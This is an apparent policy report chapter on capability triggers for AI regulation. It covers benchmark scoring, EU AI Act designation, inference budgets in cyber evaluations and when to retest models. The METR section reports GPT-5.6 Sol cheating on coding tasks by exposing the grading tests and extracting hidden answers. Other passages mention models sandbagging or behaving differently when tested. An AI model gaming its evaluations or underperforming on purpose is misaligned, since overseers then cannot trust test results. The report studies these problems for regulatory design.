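
A check before release has to establish what a model can do. A capability trigger ties extra duties to test results. It could cover a model that falls below the training-compute threshold but performs like a leading one, if someone tests it.

### What the rule has to specify

Lawmakers would have a lot to decide before anyone could apply such a rule. The table sets out an invented rule about hacking ability.

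| Decision | Invented rule | Problem if the law leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 200 unpublished hacking exercises | Developers can pick tests that suit them |
| Level | Solving half of the exercises | Nobody knows which results matter |
| Inference budget | Ten attempts per exercise, 1 million tokens each | A small budget can keep a model below the level |
| Tools | A code interpreter and common hacking software | Results for different models aren't comparable |
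| Tester | The developer, with the regulator repeating a sample | The regulator has to trust the developer's figures |
| Timing | Before release and after each major upgrade | Later improvements go untested |
| Duty | Notify the regulator and restrict access | Reaching the level changes nothing |

The test can detect gains from longer reasoning and repeated attempts only if the inference budget is large enough. The budget in this example is 2 billion tokens, or about $280 of hardware time on the earlier 100-billion-parameter model. A budget a hundred times larger would cost $28,000, still far less than a large training run. Writing good exercises would probably cost more than running them.

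Deciding when to test is difficult in Europe, because the European Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. It chose this definition for legal certainty, since companies often change a model after release and market the result under a new name. But a later version may reason much better than the first, and a rule that required only one test per model would miss the improvement. The rule should therefore list events that require a new test, such as a new version or a much larger inference budget.

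Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something similar for independent audits of AI companies. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer held, and a major release or serious incident would prompt a new review. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming results that the company had selected. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and at the highest an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two unachievable for now, so if a law relied on outside testers, those testers would still have to take some of a company's information on trust.

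### General ability and dangerous abilities

A trigger can measure general capability or one dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems. General capability is a proxy for risk, like training compute, but a closer one because it reflects gains from better data, better methods and training on another model's answers. A test of a dangerous capability is meant to measure the risk itself.

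The two kinds of trigger need different test conditions. To find out which models are the most capable, testers can give them all the same modest tools, as long as this doesn't change the ranking much. To find out whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, they have to give it whatever a capable attacker would use, or they may wrongly conclude that it can't.

The level for general capability can rise as models improve, because its purpose is to identify the leading models. The level for a dangerous capability should instead depend on how much harm the capability could do, which doesn't fall just because newer models are better.

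### Combining benchmark scores

The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests a way to measure this. It combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and compares that score with a reference model's.

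To put the benchmarks on a common scale, the method takes each model's score on a benchmark, subtracts the average score of all the models, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, this combination serves as a measure of general capability.

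This example uses invented scores for four models on two benchmarks. The science scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the coding scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 20.

| Invented model | Science | Coding | Science, standardised | Coding, standardised | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 56 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −1.13 |
| B | 48 | 32 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.13 |
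| C | 52 | 64 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| D | 64 | 88 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.98 |

When there are only two benchmarks and their scores rise together, the analysis always gives the two standardised scores the same weight, 1/√2 or about 0.71, so the combined score is about 0.71 times their sum. In this example, the combined score captures 82% of the variation between the models.

Suppose the regulator chooses model C as the reference, which sets the cut-off at 0.28. A new model, E, scores 60 in science and 52 in coding. Its standardised scores are 1.0 and −0.4, which combine to 0.42, so the rule covers it. A plain average would put E below C, at 56 against 58. The method ranks E higher because science scores vary less between models, so one point in science counts as much as two in coding.

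Hobbhahn and colleagues applied the method to 33 real models and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science, MATH level 5 contains the hardest problems from a mathematics collection, and HumanEval tests programming. To get a model's combined score, the regulator writes each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the benchmark's weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25. The weights are:

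| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 |

This score captured 69% of the variation between the models. After standardisation, each benchmark made up between 23% and 26% of the total weight. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore think a simple average would rank the models in much the same way, and they offer a version of it for regulators who want a rule that is easier to explain.

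### Where the cut-off falls

For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which put the cut-off at 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reached it, including GPT-4o. If they had used o1-preview, which scored 2.79, only two would have qualified. The choice of reference model therefore matters much more than the exact weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the enforcement authority because it depends on law and policy as well as science.

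With GPT-4o as the reference, the rule would have covered at least one model that the EU's compute threshold misses, DeepSeek-V3, which came fifth with a score of 1.83. By the earlier estimate, R1's training compute was well below the threshold, and V3's can't be higher because DeepSeek built R1 from V3.

R1 itself came 31st, because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. It scored 7.1% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing among the four options would give about 25%. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that their setup for R1 was broken and present the whole table as a demonstration. Their proposed conditions for these four benchmarks specify how to prompt the model, how random its answers should be and how many runs to average, but not how many tokens it may use. A legal version would need a token limit high enough for reasoning models to finish. Otherwise, the models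 that reason at greatest length could fall outside the rule because of a fault in the test.

A small change in the tests could also impose new duties on a developer whose model is just below the cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and about 1.6 more percentage points on GPQA Diamond would have brought it level with GPT-4o. The method as a whole appears more stable, since Hobbhahn and colleagues found that removing any one benchmark left the ranking largely intact. The resulting rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.91 to 0.93 with the original, where 1 means an identical order. Averaging three runs, as they propose for most of the benchmarks, reduces the role of luck.

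### Keeping the tests affordable

To save weaker models from unnecessary testing, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in steps, with illustrative pass marks:

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% needs no further tests.
2. The remaining models take GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5. Those below 40% and 45% respectively drop out.
3. The rest take the other benchmarks, and the developer calculates the combined score.

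The last step would include two tests of agents, which take the most work. One uses 50 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, and the other is a short version of MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. The model would have a command line, Python and a file editor. Hobbhahn and colleagues don't ask for the best scaffold, since they only need to compare models. However, testing in steps makes the early tests more important. For example, R1's faulty result of 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have ended its assessment at step one.

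Developers could run these tests themselves, since the benchmarks are public and the regulator would publish exact instructions. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the methods the developer claimed to have used, the regulator's result would be the one that counts. The regulator could also keep some questions secret to check whether a developer had trained its model on the public ones or had made it underperform.

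Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. The regulator could use only some of the questions from a more expensive benchmark. But the FrontierMath Erdős run described earlier allowed $300 per attempt, or $20,400 for one attempt at all 68 problems, so only three problems would fit within the $1,000 limit. A basket of tests chosen for low cost may therefore be a poor measure of what a model can do with a very large inference budget.

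### Replacing benchmarks that have become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so it can no longer distinguish between them. With the weights above, a model that gets 100% on all four benchmarks scores 4.90 and one that gets 99% scores 4.80, so a far more capable successor to the second model could gain only 0.10.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum. In 2025 they suspected that HumanEval no longer separated the leading models, but the three best results in their table were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, which would not meet the rule if the maximum were 100%. They would let the regulator lower the maximum, because some benchmarks contain wrongly marked questions that keep even an excellent model below 100%. The rule can be slow to react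 when one model is far ahead. GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 under the Provider Adapter harness, but two more models would have to do the same before the regulator retired the benchmark.

They recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the cut-off and the test instructions every six months. Suppose a harder coding test replaces the one in the invented example, and model C's coding score falls from 64 to 20. C is as capable as before, but its old combined score can't be compared with scores that use the new test. The regulator has to run C and a range of other models on the new test, then recalculate the weights and the cut-off, so it needs continued access to older models, which companies may have withdrawn.

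At each review, the regulator could also raise the cut-off to keep up with the most advanced models. An unchanged model could then drop out of the category. This fits the AI Act's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, but it would release its developer from the extra duties even if the model remained just as easy to misuse.

### A scale that survives new questions

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), also written for the Joint Research Centre, avoids some of this recalculation by grading the questions. It covers whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, a lower bar than systemic risk, but the same approach could in principle support a higher bar.

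They have a language model grade each question, following written instructions, by how much it demands of four abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The test set they recommend has more than 16,000 questions. A model's level in an ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. To measure one ability at a given difficulty, the testers leave out questions that demand a higher level of any other ability. This makes it less likely that a model fails a logic question because the text is very hard to understand.

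New questions can replace old ones without changing the scale, as long as the grading stays consistent. Burden and colleagues suggest giving the levels a clear meaning by matching them to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. This becomes impractical at the top of the scale, because confirming that only one person in 100,000 can answer a question would mean testing around 100,000 people. Researchers would have to extrapolate from easier questions instead.

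The regulator then combines the four abilities, either by averaging them or by requiring a minimum level in some number of them, such as three out of four. An average lets a strength make up for a weakness, while a minimum in all four would exclude a model that is weak in just one. Burden and colleagues found that the type of average made little difference to current models, because most were fairly balanced. The level the regulator chose mattered more.

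These are some of the averages they report:

| Model | Average level |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 |

Burden and colleagues describe 4.0 as a sensible middle setting and name GPT-4o as a model that would qualify, but by their own averages it would narrowly miss. The table shows why a capability trigger appeals to critics of compute thresholds. At 4.0, a distilled model with 14 billion parameters qualifies, while a Llama model about 29 times as large, with 405 billion parameters, does not.

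### Within a year of the best

Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A model released in October 2026 would qualify if it was at least as good as the best model of October 2025.

The definition updates automatically, so the regulator wouldn't have to choose a new reference model every six months. The regulator would still need an agreed measure of performance, because a model might be six months behind in mathematics and 18 months behind in hacking. The range of capability the definition covers would also depend on the pace of progress. A model 12 months behind the best might be much weaker after a year of fast progress, but almost equal after a slow one.

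A moving definition is reasonable for deciding which companies should have regular audits, since the leading developers are the most likely to produce something new and dangerous, but it works poorly for dangerous capabilities. If the best model of 2025 could help someone carry out a serious attack, an equally capable open-weight model released in 2027 could too. The later model would probably be cheaper to run and available to more people, but it would no longer count as frontier.

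### Company thresholds for dangerous capabilities

AI companies already set triggers for particular dangers. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets levels for hacking ability, including High and, above it, Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level.

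Because of the designation, OpenAI restricted access to Astra, but it still released the model. According to Axios, OpenAI said it would limit the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. Two days later, it began releasing the model more widely in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI set the threshold, judged that Astra had reached it and chose the restrictions. The pause in August shows that a trigger can take effect before the evidence is conclusive, if it applies when a developer cannot rule the capability out.

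Anthropic has a threshold called CB-2 for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because the threshold requires more than significant help with any weapon. Applying it takes judgment about how much help counts, for whom and with what kind of weapon, and in this case the company that wanted to release the model made that judgment. A regulator with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

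A legal trigger could keep the thresholds but have someone else judge whether a model has crossed them. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 partly does this through classified hacking tests, but companies may decline the review that follows, so a result above the threshold doesn't guarantee further scrutiny.

### The capability route in European law

The EU already has a legal basis for capability triggers. Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act provides for assessing high-impact capabilities with suitable technical methods, including benchmarks. The compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities, so a model trained with less compute could still qualify based on its test results.

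In practice, the European Commission does not expect developers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or take on the extra duties unless it has designated their model. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 51(3) lets the Commission make the capability condition more concrete by adding benchmarks and indicators through secondary legislation. Hobbhahn and colleagues' method is one candidate, but their study is outside advice, not Commission policy.

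Capability evidence can already remove a model from the category. A developer whose model is above the threshold can submit evidence that it doesn't match the most advanced models. The extra duties apply unless and until the Commission agrees. Safety measures generally don't help the developer's case, because they reduce a risk that the model still presents.

Conversely, Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and had already held its first meeting when enforcement was about to begin in August 2026.

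This route relies on a broad judgement with no fixed pass mark. Besides the criteria for reach and capability described earlier, Annex XIII lists the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the training compute (Mishcon de Reya, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. It could therefore designate a model trained with relatively little compute that becomes very capable as an agent. The drawback is that a developer can't calculate in advance whether its model will qualify.

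A designated developer can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give new reasons that have arisen since then. According to its *Article 52* page, the European Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission names no model designated this way in its explanation of the designation route, and an unofficial claim that it designated one in May 2026 remains unconfirmed.

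To use this power, the Commission first has to find out that a capable model exists below the threshold. The developer has no duty to report such a model, so the Commission depends on public test results, the scientific panel, complaints and its own monitoring.

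## When would a capability test miss what a deployed system can do?

A regulator can test a model it knows about and still misjudge what the deployed system can do, because a score applies to a particular combination of weights, scaffold and inference budget. The score can go out of date when any of these changes. Caparelli Piochi calls this problem evaluation staleness, in which a developer tests a model at one budget before release and customers later run it at a larger one.

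*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, gives the example of a model that succeeds at 5% of hacking attempts with 2 million tokens but might succeed at 30% with 50 million. If the law put its cut-off at 20%, the model would face extra duties only if it were tested with the larger token budget.

### What larger budgets did to hacking scores

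AISI expresses hacking ability as a time horizon. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the horizon of the leading models was roughly 2 hours when they could use 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours when they could use 50 million. A legal cut-off of 8 hours would fall between the two. The 14-hour figure is less certain, because the longest task in AISI's suite took about 12 hours when it published AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

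AISI chose the limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over several years, and it acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. Without a limit, the best models solved so many tasks that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. A low limit can therefore be sensible for tracking a trend even when it is too low to rule out a danger.

A test with a fixed token budget understates capability most on long tasks. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed grew in proportion to the time a person would take, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones regulators most want to know about.

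AISI also built two simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. One, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each. The model averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and its performance was still improving at the token limit.

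Anthropic then gave AISI a later saved version, or checkpoint, of the same model. It completed the first range in six of ten attempts and the second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The earlier version had never completed Cooling Tower. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six on the first range could be luck, but the Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely.

If a law applied to models that complete The Last Ones at least half the time, it would cover the second checkpoint but not the first. The number of attempts also matters. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would fail three times in a row about a third of the time, so a regulator who allowed only three attempts could easily conclude that it couldn't do the task.

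The ranges can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. They had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

### Testing at several budgets

Caparelli Piochi proposes testing for dangerous capabilities at a provider's maximum budget, as well as benchmarks that cover several budgets up to that maximum. Results at the maximum would show what a determined customer could achieve. Results at lower budgets would show how cheaply anyone could do it, which matters for misuse by people with little money.

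In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this at AISI. They gave six models up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks and ran each task ten times. The models could submit many answers, and software summarized the earlier part of a run when it grew too long. In half the runs, the models were told whether each answer was correct. The table compares scores at the largest budget evaluators typically use with scores at the experiment's much larger limits.

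| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

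The two software benchmarks gained little partly because evaluators already use large budgets for them. Scores on HealthBench barely improved even with more than 600 times the usual budget, so raising the budget on every test would waste money. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the experiment used only 12 problems, so each one counted for more than eight percentage points. Gains varied a lot between models, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets.

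A tester can check whether a model has more to give by comparing its score at the limit with its score at half the limit. McFadyen and colleagues use this formula:

g = (score at limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The result, g, is how many percentage points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if it kept improving at the same rate. They treat a g below one point as weak growth. On AISI's narrower hacking tasks, all ten models they examined still had a g above one point at 50 million tokens.

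Suppose a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 46% with 50 million. Then g is about 20 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the trend continued, the model would reach a legal cut-off of 50% at roughly 79 million tokens. A regulator who looked only at the 46% would exempt the model, but the slope is a reason to run a longer test. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" along these lines, by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

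A curve can flatten before a model reaches its limit. The model may have run out of time, or the software may have lost important information when it summarized a long run. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods and present their results as a lower bound on what such methods can bring out.

The rule would also have to specify what feedback a model gets. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each one was correct, and 9.3 when they weren't. For hacking, a test with feedback is often the realistic one, because an attacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, while someone asking for medical advice has no such signal.

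A single test run with a large token budget is affordable. AISI paid about $10 on average for a hacking attempt capped at 50 million tokens, and less than $60 for the most expensive one. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its suite would cost about $3,550. That is more than the $1,000 per benchmark that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested as a guide, but negligible next to the cost of training a leading model.

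AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each additional point requires a larger increase in budget than the last. If a doubling adds three percentage points, adding ten takes about ten times the budget, and the tester needs that larger budget for every task and every repeat.

Irregular, a security firm that ran similar tests alongside AISI, proposes using the cost per success to choose a budget for each attempt. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In an invented example, 1% of $2 attempts succeed, so each success costs $200. With $10 attempts, 10% succeed, and the cost per success falls to $100. With $100 attempts, 20% succeed, and it rises to $500. The $10 budget is the most efficient, and would be a natural choice for estimating the hacking costs of a criminal who attacks many targets. But a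 state trying to get into one particular network may be willing to pay $500, so tests for a capability trigger shouldn't stop at the most efficient budget.

### When nobody sets a maximum

A provider that runs its own model can declare a maximum inference budget and test the model at that budget. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model, because its users can ignore any budget the model card recommends.

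In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) regard a model's absolute ceiling as an increasingly elusive target. They propose a more useful standard based on what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. The EU's code of practice similarly requires signatories to match their test methods to the abilities of likely misusers and to the model's expected use, for example by adjusting inference compute, tools and fine-tuning, according to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

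Suppose a regulator wants to guard against an attacker with $10,000, which pays for 1,000 hacking attempts at AISI's average price. If each independent attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who makes only 100 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no successes, so a small test can easily miss what a persistent attacker can do.

The tester could make all 1,000 attempts or look for partial progress. AISI counts completed steps, and a model that regularly completes 22 of 32 is closer to a full attack than one that stops at five. Partial progress is harder to define for a task with one decisive step, such as finding a single unknown flaw.

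The regulator would also have to update the $10,000 budget as prices fall. An open-weight model stays in circulation, and its users can run it on cheaper hardware each year. It would be prudent to test the model with as much compute as an attacker could afford two or three years after release, though nobody knows that amount in advance.

Agents raise the same problem when the operator doesn't limit their working time. A regulator could base the test's token budget on how long the task would take a person. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on week-long work. Testing whether an agent can run a week-long attack would therefore require a budget of billions of tokens, far more than testing whether it can write a convincing phishing email. The estimate comes only from software and hacking tasks, and models may learn to do the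 same work with fewer tokens.

Some users also have resources that no outside tester can supply. Goemans and colleagues mention classified data, undisclosed software flaws and specialised hardware. A government that combined a model with its own list of undisclosed flaws could have a much more capable system than the one the developer tested. Testers could work with security agencies to study such cases, but the results may not apply to other countries' secrets.

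### One model with three scores

How evaluators treat cheating can change a result even more than the budget does. METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks at a 50% success rate, rather than the 80% in AISI's figures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a suite of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

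METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

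The table shows the time horizon under three ways of scoring those attempts, and the result under an invented legal cut-off of 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 24-hour cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
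| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Above |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Even the usual method's interval includes the cut-off, so chance alone could have put the model on either side of it.

Each scoring rule would cause problems if used in law. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, and its developer may avoid legal duties because the model behaved badly. If cheating counts as success, the score measures the model's skill at finding loopholes in the test, which may have little to do with long software projects. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The best remedy is to fix the loopholes and run those tasks again. Until then, a regulator could publish all three figures and apply the duties if any plausible reading exceeded the cut-off.

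METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement may well be right, but a court would find it harder to review than a score and a pass mark.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a low score weaker evidence of low ability.

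### Mistakes in the benchmark

Grading errors in a benchmark can also put a model on the wrong side of a cut-off. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but one problem in five has a faulty check that rejects correct solutions. If the faults are spread evenly, the model scores 48% and falls below a cut-off of 50%. Once someone repairs the checks, the same model scores 60% and exceeds the cut-off.

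Errors can raise scores too. A check may accept a program that doesn't work, or the answers may have leaked into the training data. Evaluators sometimes use another model to mark the answers, as McFadyen and colleagues did for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, and that model can score an answer too high or too low.

Correcting a benchmark is especially awkward when the cut-off comes from a reference model's score, because the regulator has to retest that model too, as it does when it replaces a benchmark. The law should therefore name the version of each benchmark and say what happens to earlier decisions after a correction. A sensible rule would let a developer ask for a new assessment but keep the developer's duties in place until the regulator finished it. It would also let the regulator reopen a case when a correction raised a model's score.

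### When to test again

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) already provides for repeated testing. Signatories run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, which a company may define by measures such as inference compute, training compute, time or the number of people with access. If the results are worrying, the company must look more closely or carry out a full risk assessment. It must also do a full assessment before release and again when specified conditions arise later.

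The chapter's introduction adds that risk assessments should consider the computing resources available at inference time, as far as a company can reasonably foresee them. This addresses the weakness in training-compute thresholds, but companies still have a lot of discretion. Inference compute is only one example of a trigger, so a company could choose a time-based trigger instead. It must still justify its choice in its safety framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

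Every 12 months, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds for concern, a signatory must also review the framework itself. In the review, the signatory considers how it expects to develop its models, and how it expects people to use them, over the next 12 months. The review checks the signatory's procedures and doesn't by itself require new tests of every model.

The code's main limitation is its scope, because the chapter applies only to models that the AI Act classifies as having systemic risk. The chapter's drafters said in a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. The code requires no retests of a model below the training-compute threshold unless the Commission designates it as having systemic risk, however large its users' inference budgets become.

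An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy required reassessment after either a set rise in effective compute or a set period of time. Effective compute is training compute adjusted upward for methods that let a model learn more from the same number of operations. The compute trigger leads to a quick reassessment when a company trains a much stronger model, and the time limit covers slower gains from scaffolds and larger inference budgets. But if a customer raised the inference budget a hundredfold the day after a test, neither trigger would prompt a reassessment until the period ended.

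Requiring a new test after a large budget increase or a new version, as suggested earlier, would cover that case and the second Mythos Preview checkpoint, but it would miss a better scaffold built outside the company. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards, research papers and code-sharing sites, and test again when a new technique appears. If the model is open-weight, developers can't recall downloaded copies after a retest, but they can use the results to warn potential victims and the cloud companies that host the model.

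### Leaving a margin for error

A false alarm can mean extra tests, paperwork and perhaps a delayed release for the developer, but a missed danger can do far more harm. That is a reason to set a larger safety margin for open-weight models than for models a provider can restrict or withdraw.

The company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* already include a margin of sorts, because they call for protective measures as a model approaches a dangerous capability, before it clearly has it. A law might set the danger level at 50% success on a capability test and require closer testing at 30%. The lower threshold would catch more models that could reach 50% with a better scaffold, but also more that never would. These false alarms would be tolerable if the early trigger led only to further tests, but harder to justify if it blocked a release.

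The size of the margin could depend on a forecast of later improvement. The EU's code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves beyond human control. It later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and concluded that it was a low-risk incremental improvement, as expected.

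Goemans and colleagues think forecasts are most promising for inference, where performance often follows a measurable curve. Gains from scaffolds are harder to forecast, because a new design can suddenly improve performance. They also concede that developers can't yet rely on forecasts for important safety decisions. A forecast is therefore a better reason to widen a margin or retest sooner than to exempt a model.

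These judgements depend on who makes them. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. That review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes similar terms for GPT-5, under which outside testers could publish freely about the released model but needed approval for anything based on access before release.

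Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and observe waiting periods when staff move between auditors and AI companies. They also want to explore ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. A legal trigger would also need to give testers the right to send their full results to the regulator without the developer's permission.

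Incident reports can serve as a second trigger when testing fails. Under the EU's code, serious incidents or near misses are grounds for reviewing a company's safety framework, even if they involve another company's similar model. The law firm BCLP says that companies must report within two days if a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

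An incident can reveal a combination of tools, budget and persistence that no tester thought to try. A regulator could respond by requiring a retest of the model involved, and of others of similar ability, under the same conditions. Near misses are especially valuable because they can prompt a retest before anyone is harmed. But a company can report only the incidents it learns about, and it may never hear of an attack carried out with downloaded weights on a private server. Even when investigators find the attack, they may not be able to tell which model the attacker used.

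## Is training compute still useful as a first filter?

Thorough testing takes money and skilled staff, so no regulator could require it of everyone who trains a model. The law therefore needs a rule to decide beforehand who has to test. A training-compute threshold can serve as that rule without determining which models are dangerous. It only has to include nearly all the dangerous ones, leave out most of the others, and be cheap enough to apply to every developer.

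### The case for sorting by compute

Training compute is a crude sign of risk, so Heim and Koessler argue that crossing the threshold should mainly lead to duties such as notifying the government and running tests. Decisions about costly safeguards should wait for the test results. They make an exception for a few precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, provided that the developer can relax them if the model turns out to be harmless.

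Timing is a large part of Heim and Koessler's argument. A developer knows its training compute in advance, so it has time to secure its data centre. It can't get test results until there is a model to test, and they consider attempts to forecast those results highly unreliable.

Heim and Koessler also think a compute threshold is harder to cheat than a capability test. A developer who uses less compute with the same methods will usually get a weaker model. A test score is easier to lower without weakening the model, because the developer can choose favourable tests or make the model underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. However, better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler call this progress rather than evasion, but either way a capable model ends up below the regulator's threshold.

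Other areas of law use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and only then carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. But a platform that keeps gaining users will eventually reach that threshold, while a model's training compute stays the same after release, no matter how much users improve its performance.

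### Hooker's objections

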